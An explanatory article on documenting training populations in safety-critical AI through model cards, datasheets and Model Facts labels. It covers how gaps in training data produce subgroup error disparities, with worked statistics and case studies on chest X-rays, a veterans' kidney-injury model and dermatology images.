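# Documenting Training Populations and Known Limitations in Safety-Critical AI Models

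## Model cards, training populations and safety-critical uses

A model card is a short structured document in which the developers of a machine-learning model state its purpose, the data they trained and tested it on, how well it performs and where nobody should use it. Without this information, a hospital might buy a program that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function, and not know that the developers built it almost entirely from men's records.

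A model's training population is the people whose data it learned from. A machine-learning model works out a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones, so its accuracy for any one person depends partly on whether the past cases included similar people. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes a model trained on the records of US veterans, 94% of them male. If a hospital bought a model trained mostly on men and wasn't told so, the women on its wards might get worse warnings than the men, and their doctors would have no reason to suspect it.

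### Safety-critical uses

A use is safety-critical if an error can injure or kill someone, or deprive them of their liberty. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, treat an unwanted outcome as a safety matter only when the harm to people passes a threshold of severity. By this standard, surgical robots, self-driving cars, and programs that advise on medical treatment or prison parole easily qualify. A spam filter that blocks an important email does not, because any serious harm is delayed and hypothetical. The exact threshold is a social choice. They point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aircraft.

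Whether software is safety-critical depends on how it is used. A face-matching program's errors matter far more when police use it to pick out a suspect than when it sorts holiday photographs.

Applications where errors have severe consequences also tend to have little data for training and testing. A web advertising company can train on billions of examples and check the results against millions of clicks. The developers of a surgical robot may have only recordings of elementary suturing by well-trained surgeons, which Varshney and Alemzadeh warn might not represent a real operation. Buyers therefore most need a frank account of the training data in safety-critical uses, where the data are likely to be poorest.

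### Where model cards came from

In 2018 machine learning had no standard form for documenting a model's training population and limitations, although medicine already had TRIPOD, a checklist for journal articles about prediction models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. They presented the idea at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019.

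Much of the complaint in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was that researchers had found systematic errors in commercial models for face detection, criminal justice and other purposes only after release, once the people affected had reported them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face. She and her collaborators later documented disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Other industries had also found such problems late. Car makers added crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

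Mitchell and colleagues wanted the same breakdown for models, with separate performance figures for each subgroup instead of one average. They also wanted figures for combinations of traits, citing a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for factory work, and the judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. An example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs shows why such combinations matter in software. The program missed smiles at a higher rate among men as a whole, but among older men the most noticeable problem was that a much larger share of the smiles it reported were not smiles.

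"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that its proposal has limits. A card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and the paper considers it unlikely that any standard could soon rule out misleading ones. It asks that a card describe the training data as fully as the test data where possible. When developers cannot do this, for example because the training data are proprietary, it asks for basic figures on how the groups are distributed. Even those figures would have been enough to warn the hospital with the kidney program.

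### Datasheets and Model Facts labels

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documentation for datasets that is similar to model cards. The proposal follows the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators answer questions about why and how they collected it, including which subpopulations it identifies and in what proportions. They are supposed to answer by hand, because the process is meant to make them reflect on their choices as much as to inform others.

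A datasheet for a collection of hospital records would give the share of women in the data, while a model card for a kidney-injury program would give the program's accuracy for women. Developers can train many models on one dataset, and these may perform very differently for the same minority, so neither document replaces the other. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, classifies two other formats the same way, grouping FactSheets with model cards as descriptions of models and Dataset Nutrition Labels with datasheets as descriptions of data.

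None of these formats suits a doctor with a patient waiting. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Model Facts label, designed for such readers, which explains on a single page how and when to use a model's output in a clinical decision, and how and when not to. The idea came from a planning meeting about a model built to predict, at admission, which patients would die in hospital. The model was meant to help staff talk early with those patients about the goals of their care, but someone asked whether it could also decide who should go to intensive care.

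An older model of deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They were, because hospitals admitted them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who treated them less because of the low score would have removed the care that was protecting them. To guard against such misuse, the label proposed by Sendak and colleagues gives prominent space to directions and warnings, as drug packaging does. They also want a new label, with performance figures from local patients, each time a model moves to a new setting.

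### The training population, the test population and the population of use

Moving a model to a new setting is risky because the populations involved in training, testing and using it may differ. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the training population from the test population, on whom developers measure accuracy, and the population of use, about whom the deployed model makes predictions. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later. Medical records can be skewed less visibly, if the only patients with data on a condition are those whom doctors thought ill enough to send for further screening.

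Suresh and Guttag call it representation bias when the training data contain too little about part of the population the model will be used on, and evaluation bias when the test data do not properly reflect that population. The two often occur together, and evaluation bias then hides representation bias. Developers commonly split one set of records at random into training and test data. In the kidney example, men would make up most of the test data as well as the training data, so the overall accuracy would mostly reflect accuracy for men.

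Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it a misnomer to describe the training and test parts of a split dataset as independent, since both come from the same source. Using test data from another source does not necessarily help. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, note that researchers often choose a dataset for convenience, and argue for estimating performance in the population and setting where people intend to use the model.

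### Measures of accuracy

Almost every account of how well a medical model works uses the same four terms. In an example group of 1,000 patients, 100 go on to develop kidney injury.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly flags. If it flags 80 of the 100, its sensitivity is 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If it leaves 810 of the other 900 alone, its specificity is 90%.
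- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. With an AUC of 0.85 it ranks the pair correctly 85 times in 100; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- **External validation** is a test on data from places or people that played no part in building the model. A program with an AUC of 0.85 on records from its home hospital might manage only 0.75 at another.

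Lowering the score at which an alarm sounds increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the model catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on whose interests are considered. Mitchell and colleagues observe that in surveillance, the people watching may care most about missed detections, while those being watched may care most about false ones.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives the chance that a particular alarm is right. In the example, the model raises 170 alarms, of which 80, or nearly half, are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were going to fall ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. AUC doesn't give this chance either, because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is. It also reflects only the order of the scores, so a program that halved every risk estimate would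 have the same AUC. Sendak and colleagues conclude that AUC offers no guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert.

An average can also hide a failure group, a subgroup or type of case on which the model is much less accurate than it is overall. Suppose that 90 of the 100 patients with kidney injury are men, and that the model catches 77 of the men and 3 of the 10 women. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but its sensitivity is 86% for men and 30% for women.

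External validation is needed because models appear more accurate on the data used to build them than on new data. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 patients from a trauma trial. They used samples of various sizes to build models that predicted death within 28 days, deliberately included ten predictors unrelated to the outcome, and tested each model on the same patients used to build it. With small samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815.

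Passing one external test does not show that a model will work elsewhere either. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. Collins and colleagues would prefer that no model be called "validated", because readers can mistake the word for approval.

### Known limitations, untested groups and unknown failures

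Accuracy figures cover only what somebody has measured, and the reason a figure is missing matters in practice. A known limitation is a weakness that people have observed, like the smile detector's errors on older men. An untested group is one for which nobody has results. For example, the smile detector's developers could not report how it performed on darker skin because its photographs had no skin type labels. They noted this gap on the card and added that other research had linked skin type to disproportionate errors. The specimen Model Facts label for a sepsis prediction program addresses a similar gap with an instruction not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation.

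An unknown failure is one that nobody has thought to look for. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a fatal crash in which a car on autopilot did not brake for a tall, white truck across its path, with a bright sky behind it. This was the first known death in over 130 million miles driven with the system, and it resulted from a combination of circumstances that few testers would have thought to stage.

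The same two researchers separate risk, where the odds of harm are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are unknown. A doctor who knows that the kidney program misses 70% of women's cases can order blood tests for women whatever the program reports. If nobody has tested the program on women, the doctor cannot tell whether the extra tests are worthwhile, and the hospital has to run its own trial or not use the program for women. A card cannot list an unknown failure, but developers can add it once it appears in use. Users of an early program for scoring toxic comments found that it handled words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly. A later version did better, and the example card for that program gives results for both versions.

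Leaving out information in a model card causes more trouble than admitting a gap, because a reader who finds no entry for women cannot tell whether the developers checked and found no difference or never checked. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to name any relevant group absent from the test data and to record as unknown any risks they considered but could not determine.

### Who reads a card

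A clinician must decide whether to act on the program's output for an individual patient. In the interview study *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians complained about developers' jargon. They wanted information about the program to be available throughout use, preferably inside the software, and in terms that medical training covers, such as false positives.

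A procurement committee decides whether to buy the program, which wards may use it, and whether to require a local test first. These decisions affect thousands of patients, and to make them the committee needs a description of the training population detailed enough to compare with the hospital's own patients. Sendak and colleagues suggest giving ongoing oversight to a body like the hospital committees that already monitor medicines and their side effects.

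Regulators decide whether a product may go on sale and what its makers must disclose. US health officials, for example, set disclosure requirements for predictive tools in certified health-record software. Outside researchers can use a missing subgroup figure to decide what to test next. They may also want to repeat the work without the original records, and Gebru and colleagues suggest that a good datasheet would let them reconstruct a comparable dataset.

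Patients seldom choose the model, but they can question a result or ask for another test. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to pursue remedies. To do so, patients must first learn that a model was involved, and even clinicians may not know. Sendak and colleagues left open how to inform a doctor who receives a text notification with no sign that it came from a model.

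## How gaps in training data cause errors concentrated in particular groups

Developers train a model by adjusting it to minimize its average error on past cases. Each case normally counts equally in that average, so a group with few cases has little influence on the model. The model can therefore perform poorly for that group even when its average error is low.

### Training minimizes an average

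Let p_g be group g's share of the training data, and R_g(f) the average error that a rule f makes on people in that group. Training looks for the rule with the lowest value of

R(f) = sum over groups of p_g × R_g(f).

When a hospital uses the model, the weight on each group's error changes. The average error becomes the sum of q_g × R_g(f), where q_g is the group's share of the people the hospital runs it on. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on a weighted sum of this kind. If a group with a high error rate is rare in the training data but common in the hospital, the model will do worse in use than in development.

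The developers of a fictional screening program test it on 1,000 people who have a disease, 950 from group A and 50 from group B. It detects 874 of the cases in A and 30 of those in B, so its sensitivity is 92% in A and 60% in B. The developers publish only the overall sensitivity, 90.4%. At a hospital where half the people with the disease belong to group B, the same program's sensitivity would be 76%, and it would miss 240 of every 1,000 cases instead of 96.

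The hospital could not have worked this out from the overall sensitivity of 90.4%, even if it had known that B supplied 5% of the test cases. That figure means sensitivity is between about 90% and 95% in A, but it could be anything from 0 to 100% in B. With both subgroup results, the hospital could recalculate overall sensitivity using each group's share of its own patients who have the disease, since sensitivity concerns only them. The result would still be an estimate, because different equipment or sicker patients could change the sensitivity within each group.

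If the training data had the same mix, there would be little pressure to fix the problem. Detecting 16 more cases in group B would raise its sensitivity to 92% and close the gap, but detecting 17 more in group A would lower the average error by more.

A group's small share of the training data does not necessarily lead to poor results for that group. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that if the same prediction rule is best for everyone, a model trained mostly on one group will also work for another.

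### Uncertainty in small test groups

The 60% detection rate for group B comes from 50 people, and another 50 might have given a rather different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The interval is about 46% to 72% for group B, where the program detected 30 of 50 cases, and 90% to 94% for group A. The program is clearly worse for group B, but it might miss as few as about 28% of that group's cases or as many as about 54%.

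A perfect score can be just as uninformative. Suppose the developers also tested 20 cases from a third group and the program missed none. If its true miss rate in that group were 14%, it would still detect all 20 cases about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore cannot rule out a miss rate near 14%, well above the 8% in group A.

To estimate B's sensitivity to within plus or minus five percentage points, the developers would need about 370 cases from B. If they recruited without regard to group, they would need about 7,400 cases in all. Combining traits makes the shortage worse. If half of B's 50 cases are women and a fifth of those women are over 75, only five cases remain. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the usual response, dropping such groups or merging them into a category such as "other",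 and presents a regression method that can give usable estimates for groups of fewer than 25.

The usual formulas for intervals also become less reliable in small groups. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a common type of nominally 95% interval contained the true value only 91.4% of the time in groups of ten. That paper also compared two kinds of clinical model across 156 subgroups, only 57 of which were large enough for an adequate comparison. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for checking models, uses a different method for AUC intervals in groups of 50 or fewer because the standard one performs very poorly there. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson's method for sensitivity and specificity, which also gives the 46% to 72% interval above.

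A report of "no significant difference" between groups may mean only that the test was too weak to find one. *FairTree* (2026) simulated samples of 500 people in which the model performed worse for the smaller group. One statistical test usually found the gap even when that group made up 20% of the sample, while another had little chance of finding it at any group size.

### Bias, variance and noise

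In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide each group's error into three parts to find out why a gap exists. If developers trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, the predictions for any one patient would vary from sample to sample.

- **Variance** is the error that comes from this scatter.
- **Bias** is the error that comes from a difference between the typical prediction and the best one possible with the recorded information. It has nothing to do with prejudice here.
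- **Noise** is the error that even the best prediction would make, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

When developers measure squared error, a group's expected error is the sum of noise, bias and variance, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part. The same form holds for yes-or-no predictions, but the terms include extra weights.

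Collecting more cases of the same kind mainly reduces variance. A large difference in bias between groups suggests that the model is too rigid to fit both, so developers need a more flexible one. Reducing noise requires new information about each patient. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can be equally accurate for both unless it gets more information or does worse than it could for at least one group.

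Chen and colleagues tested the method on census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people narrowed that gap by 40%. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap between women and men of about four percentage points in missed cases and eight in false alarms.

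A second test used the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients to predict deaths in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. A group's share of the training data is evidently a poor guide to its error rate when other factors also affect that rate.

### Causes of group errors and what more data can cure

The simplest cause is too few examples from a group, which makes predictions for that group depend on the few individuals who happened to be in the data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculated the effect for a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care. An existing formula gave a minimum sample size of 511 patients. A random sample of that size from their hospital data would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients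 and 13 Asian patients.

With ethnicity as a predictor, the formula gave a required sample size of 795 patients. Even with that many, the 95% interval around an individual's estimated risk would average 35 percentage points wide for Asian patients and 13 for White patients, a gap that the overall average of 17 doesn't show. More data can fix this, and using all 20,413 patients largely did. Leaving ethnicity out also made the intervals about equally wide across groups, but a model without it cannot correct for differences in risk that its other predictors don't capture.

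Another cause is that the same signs can mean different things in different groups. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) gives the example of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, whose symptoms can differ in women. A rule fitted mostly to men will rely too heavily on men's symptoms. Adding women's records helps if the model can apply a different rule to women. To do that, it needs each patient's sex, or other inputs that reveal it, and enough flexibility to use them. A model that is too rigid will only fit women better by fitting men worse.

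Developers can instead train a separate model for each group, but each model then has less data. When Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary work, errors rose in every group.

Label bias means that the recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, in one group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines what happens when doctors order fewer diagnostic tests for one group. Sick patients who are never tested are recorded as healthy, and a model trained on those records learns to treat similar patients as healthy. The choice of outcome can have the same effect. For example, one program used past spending on care to represent patients' health needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients.

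Adding more records with the same errors does not fix the problem, and an ordinary test will not reveal it if the test records contain those errors too. In the screening example, suppose another 25 people in group B had the disease but no doctor had diagnosed them, and the program missed them all. Its real sensitivity in B would be 30 out of 75, or 40%, but the developers would still report 60%. Fixing this requires better outcome data, for example from testing everyone in a sample regardless of what their doctors suspected.

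Errors also concentrate in groups whose measurements are worse. Breast tissue partly obscures the chest in X-rays, and abdominal ultrasound gives poorer images of obese patients. Petersen and colleagues treat missing measurements as a similar problem. Women's hormone levels fluctuate more than men's and affect many diagnoses, so a model without hormone measurements may have a harder task in women. Collecting more images of the same quality would not make each image clearer, so developers need better images or additional measurements.

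Finally, developers may choose an alarm threshold that suits the majority. In the census test, using a cut-off of 0.5 for both sexes produced different error rates for men and women. The model wrongly labeled 11% of lower-earning men as high earners but only 3% of lower-earning women, and it missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women. If a screening program's scores run lower in group B than in group A, a threshold chosen on A's data will miss more of B's cases, however much data the developers collect. A lower threshold for B would catch more of those cases but would also cause more false alarms. Reporting AUC for each group would not reveal the problem, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

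These causes often occur together. The symptoms of acute coronary syndrome can differ in women, and *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* adds that women may receive delayed care as a result, which can distort the diagnoses in their records. Adding more women's records would give a model more examples of these symptoms but would not correct the distorted diagnoses.

### How error falls as a group's data grow

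Where more data do help, developers need to know how much. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce. The second is error that anyone's data can reduce. The third, δ_g, is what remains however much data the developers collect. The constants σ_g and τ_g set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly they shrink.

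A simple case shows why both n_g and n matter. Suppose disease raises a blood marker by the same amount in both groups, but the marker starts at a higher level in B. Everyone's records help estimate the rise, but only B's records can establish B's starting level.

The first term can shrink very slowly. On photographs of skin lesions, Rolf and colleagues estimated p at 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over. At that rate, halving the term takes 32 times as many older patients in the training data. Younger patients' photographs barely improved results for the older group, although the older group's photographs helped the younger one.

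Each additional case from a group reduces error by less than the one before, so if the constants are the same for every group, the best training set includes smaller groups at more than their population share. Average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p+1). A group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data if p is 1, and about 12% if p is 0.5. This holds even for a developer who cares only about the overall average, because the 51st case from B reduces average error by more than the 951st from A.

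Developers who cannot collect more data from group B can give more weight to the B cases they have. If B supplies 5% of the data, counting each B case 19 times gives B half the influence. Anything unusual about those few people would also count 19 times. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, methods of this kind helped most when a group was very small, but they helped less than a well-chosen training set, and on one dataset reweighting made errors worse.

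The formula is better at describing general trends than at guiding decisions about which data to buy. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to estimate the best mix of genres for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The formula also assumes that adding data never makes a model worse, but it did with the skin photographs. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving out that study's images raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

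### Theory since 2024

A group's share of the training data matters a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. In a later paper, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to explain this difference by how a model represents the groups internally. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and its last layer makes the prediction from that list. If patients with the same diagnosis have similar lists regardless of group, a last layer fitted to one group will also work for the other.

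The separation between groups can be measured by a distance, ε, which is 0 when their distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. If two models differ only in the mix of groups used to fit the last layer, it can be proved that a group's accuracy differs between them by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy. When overall accuracy is the same, an ε of 0.02 means the mix can change a group's accuracy by no more than four percentage points. An ε of 0.2 raises that limit to 40 points, which guarantees very little.

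In tests, how clearly a model separated subgroups predicted fairly well how much their mix in the fine-tuning data affected its accuracy. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing it by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two or three percentage points. A model card that lists patients' age, sex and ethnicity but not the equipment and views used could therefore omit the most important gap in the training data.

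Alloula and colleagues warn against using their result as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups. Their categories were coarse, and a finding about white and non-white patients could hide differences among the many groups counted as non-white. Estimates of ε are also least reliable for small groups, where developers most need them.

A model can make more errors on one group even when the training data represents each group equally. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that models tend to favor whichever group is easier to learn, even in balanced data. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this effect mathematically, comparing the error gap between two groups when each has its own model with the gap when they share one. Under some conditions the shared model has the larger gap even though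 the groups are the same size, and making the model bigger does not always remove it. Stopping training earlier or penalizing complicated rules more heavily can reduce it. The analysis covers linear models and a simplified kind of neural network, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in a hospital system.

The group with less data is not always the one most harmed by the shortage. The linear models in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) use one set of estimated weights for both groups, so any error in the weights affects both. How much it harms each group depends on that group's characteristics. For example, an error in the weight for blood pressure does more harm in the group whose blood pressure varies more.

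### Harder tasks and different base rates

Some performance gaps between groups would remain even if developers had unlimited, representative data and used them as well as possible, because groups often differ in how common a disease is and how it presents. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that unequal results are weak evidence of a faulty model.

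Suppose a program correctly estimates each person's risk of a disease, which is either 50% or 5%, and flags everyone at 50%. In one group of 1,000 people, 200 are at high risk and 800 at low risk. The program flags 100 of the 140 people who have the disease, a sensitivity of 71%. In a second group of 1,000, 60 are at high risk and 940 at low risk. The program flags 30 of the 77 people who have the disease, a sensitivity of 39%. Its sensitivity is far lower in the second group even though it estimated everyone's risk correctly.

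Forcing the two figures to match could do harm, because the easiest way to equalize accuracy is often to worsen predictions for the group with the better ones. Petersen and colleagues consider this especially undesirable in medicine. Pfohl and colleagues propose a fairer comparison, which reweights the whole population to resemble the group in question and then checks whether a gap remains. In the example, the gap would disappear. They acknowledge that a bad model can also pass this check, since it may not distinguish a gap caused by the mix of patients from one caused by too little training data.

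The objection is mathematically correct, but a developer who relies on it needs substantial evidence. Different base rates do not explain every gap. In the intensive care data used by Chen and colleagues, 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 10.9% of Black patients died in hospital, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Noise is also hard to estimate when records contain many variables. If a group's error stops falling as data are added, the task may be harder for that group, or the model may be too inflexible to fit the group's data.

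The cause of a model's higher error rate in one group can be uncertain. For example, models detect some conditions on chest X-rays less well in women even when trained only on women, which suggests that anatomy makes the task harder. But *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes later experiments on two widely used X-ray collections in which researchers attributed the gap between the sexes to peculiarities of the datasets.

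When a task is harder for one group, how much harder depends on the information available. Petersen and colleagues argue that developers should look for better data as well as more of it. They cite a dermatology project that greatly reduced the performance gap between skin colors by further training its models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

The risk to a patient is also the same whether a gap is caused by anatomy or a shortage of data. Suppose that in the first screening example, 10% of each group has the disease and specificity is 90% for both. About 1 in 100 people the program clears in group A would have the disease, compared with nearly 1 in 20 in group B. A doctor deciding whether to order another test needs to know about this difference.

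## Experiments that change who is in the training data

An ordinary test can show a gap between groups without showing its cause. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chest X-ray model did better on patients aged 40 to 64 than on younger or older ones in three large collections. These younger and older patients were also scarcer in the training data. Their scarcity may have caused the gap, or their X-rays may be harder to interpret. To separate these explanations, researchers change the mix of people in the training data, keep everything else the same, and compare the results for each group.

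### Varying the share of women in chest X-ray data

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, ran this experiment by varying patients' sex. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions, to build training sets of equal size in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. They matched the number of cases of each condition between the men's and women's images, so that any effect of having fewer women could not be due to having fewer cases of a condition such as pneumonia. They trained a neural network on each set, measured its AUC for men and women separately, and repeated the procedure with 20 random splits of the data.

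Networks trained only on X-rays of men did worse on women than networks trained only on X-rays of women, and the reverse held for men. The same drop appeared with two other network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. Even when women supplied a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for women was significantly lower than when they supplied half.

Above that level, adding more images of women made no measurable difference. A network trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on women as one trained on women alone. A developer with an all-female training set could therefore replace half of it with images of men and greatly improve the results for men, with no detectable loss for women. This fits the diminishing returns that Rolf and colleagues described.

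Because only the sex mix changed, the experiment is good evidence that the mix caused the drop. It is weaker evidence of how large the drop would be in a hospital. Larrazabal and colleagues plotted the AUCs without giving an average loss, and an AUC doesn't show how many more women would go undiagnosed. The 20 splits reshuffled the same patients, so the significance tests show that the drop was consistent within that collection, not that it would be the same size elsewhere. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its errors were in both the training and test data.

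A model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still be biased if most of the patients with the disease are of one sex. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) tested this with photoacoustic tomography, which uses light and sound to image tissue. The researchers trained models to detect artery disease on data in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or confined to men. The models learned to use signs of sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, which biased their results. The test pool held only 40 cases, so the size of the bias is uncertain. A model card for such a system could truthfully report that half the training population was female without reporting how many of the women had the disease.

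### The veterans' kidney-injury model

Changing one thing at a time is harder with hospital records, because a new group of patients usually comes from a different hospital. The best-documented case is the kidney-injury model trained mostly on male US veterans, which Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019. According to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, they used records of 703,782 patients. The model predicted 55.8% of all episodes of acute kidney injury in hospital and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis. It predicted 44.8% of episodes in women and 56.0% in men.

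DeepMind did not release its model, so researchers at the University of Michigan built an approximation using data from 278,813 hospital stays by veterans at 118 hospitals. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) describes the work, which Cao and colleagues first published in 2022. The computers available to them could not train DeepMind's main neural network efficiently, so they used DeepMind's second-best type of model, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Every six hours, the model estimated a patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. Its AUC among veterans was 0.82, compared with 0.89 for DeepMind's own tree model, so the findings about women strictly apply only to the approximation.

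Cao then tested the model on 99,248 stays at Michigan's own hospital, where half the patients were women. For kidney injury of any severity, the model ranked women by risk about as well as it ranked men. It did worse for women than for men when predicting severe injury. In severe injury, creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, at least triples or reaches a very high level.

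To see whether women's records would help, Cao extended the model's 160 trees with ten more, trained on about 33,000 other stays at Michigan. These are the AUCs for severe injury before and after the update:

| Test patients | Model | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | Original | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.128 |
| Veterans | Updated | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.138 |
| Michigan | Original | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.064 |
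| Michigan | Updated | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.030 |

The added data removed about half of the gap at Michigan and none of it among veterans. Only 94 women in the entire veterans' cohort developed severe kidney injury. Cao concluded that the shortage of women in the original data could not be the whole explanation, because if it were, the added data should have improved the results for female veterans too.

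Another possibility was that female veterans differed medically from the women at Michigan. To check this, Cao selected Michigan patients who resembled female veterans in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model's AUC for these women was 0.856, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the 0.691 for female veterans. Cao thought differences in how the veterans' hospitals cared for women were the more likely explanation. But the study did not measure those differences, and Cao acknowledged that the small number of severe cases among female veterans could have distorted the test.

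The small number of cases makes it doubtful that the update harmed female veterans. Their AUC fell by two points, but the 95% interval around each figure is about 12 points wide. The gap between men and women is much more certain, since their intervals do not come close to overlapping.

Cao's reasoning about the cause is also open to question. The ten trees trained at Michigan may have learned how kidney injury develops under Michigan's testing and treatment practices, and that would not help women in a different health system. Adding records from more female veterans might still have narrowed the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

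The improvement at Michigan also does not show what women's records contributed, because the update changed the hospital and the sex mix together. The AUC for men rose by six points too, so much of the nine-point gain for women may have come from having any local records at all. A second update using only Michigan men would have separated the two effects. Other work suggests that local data matter a great deal. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* describes a model that worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it to local patients. In the University of Michigan's account of the study, Cao calls the update a workaround for hospitals that lack the resources to build their own model.

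The kidney model's weaker performance on women may not extend to every ward. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* trained intensive care models on one sex and tested them on the other. It found no problem with the transfer after correcting for different rates of kidney injury. One possible reason is that intensive care units monitor every patient closely, so the records depend less on whom a doctor chooses to test. This explanation would support Cao's suspicion about patterns of care, but neither study examined it directly.

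### Skin tone, rare diseases and fine-tuning

Programs that diagnose skin disease from photographs raise the same problem, that several things change at once. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, collected photographs of patients with a range of skin tones and confirmed each diagnosis by laboratory examination of tissue. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reuses the collection and reports 656 images of 78 diseases, with 208 on light skin, 241 on medium and 207 on dark.

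Existing programs did badly on these images. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study, their AUCs were 29% to 40% below the figures their developers had originally obtained. Dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed to the drop. The researchers then fine-tuned the programs, training them further on a small set of new images from the diverse collection. This closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. Training methods designed to make models more robust did not correct the bias when used without diverse images.

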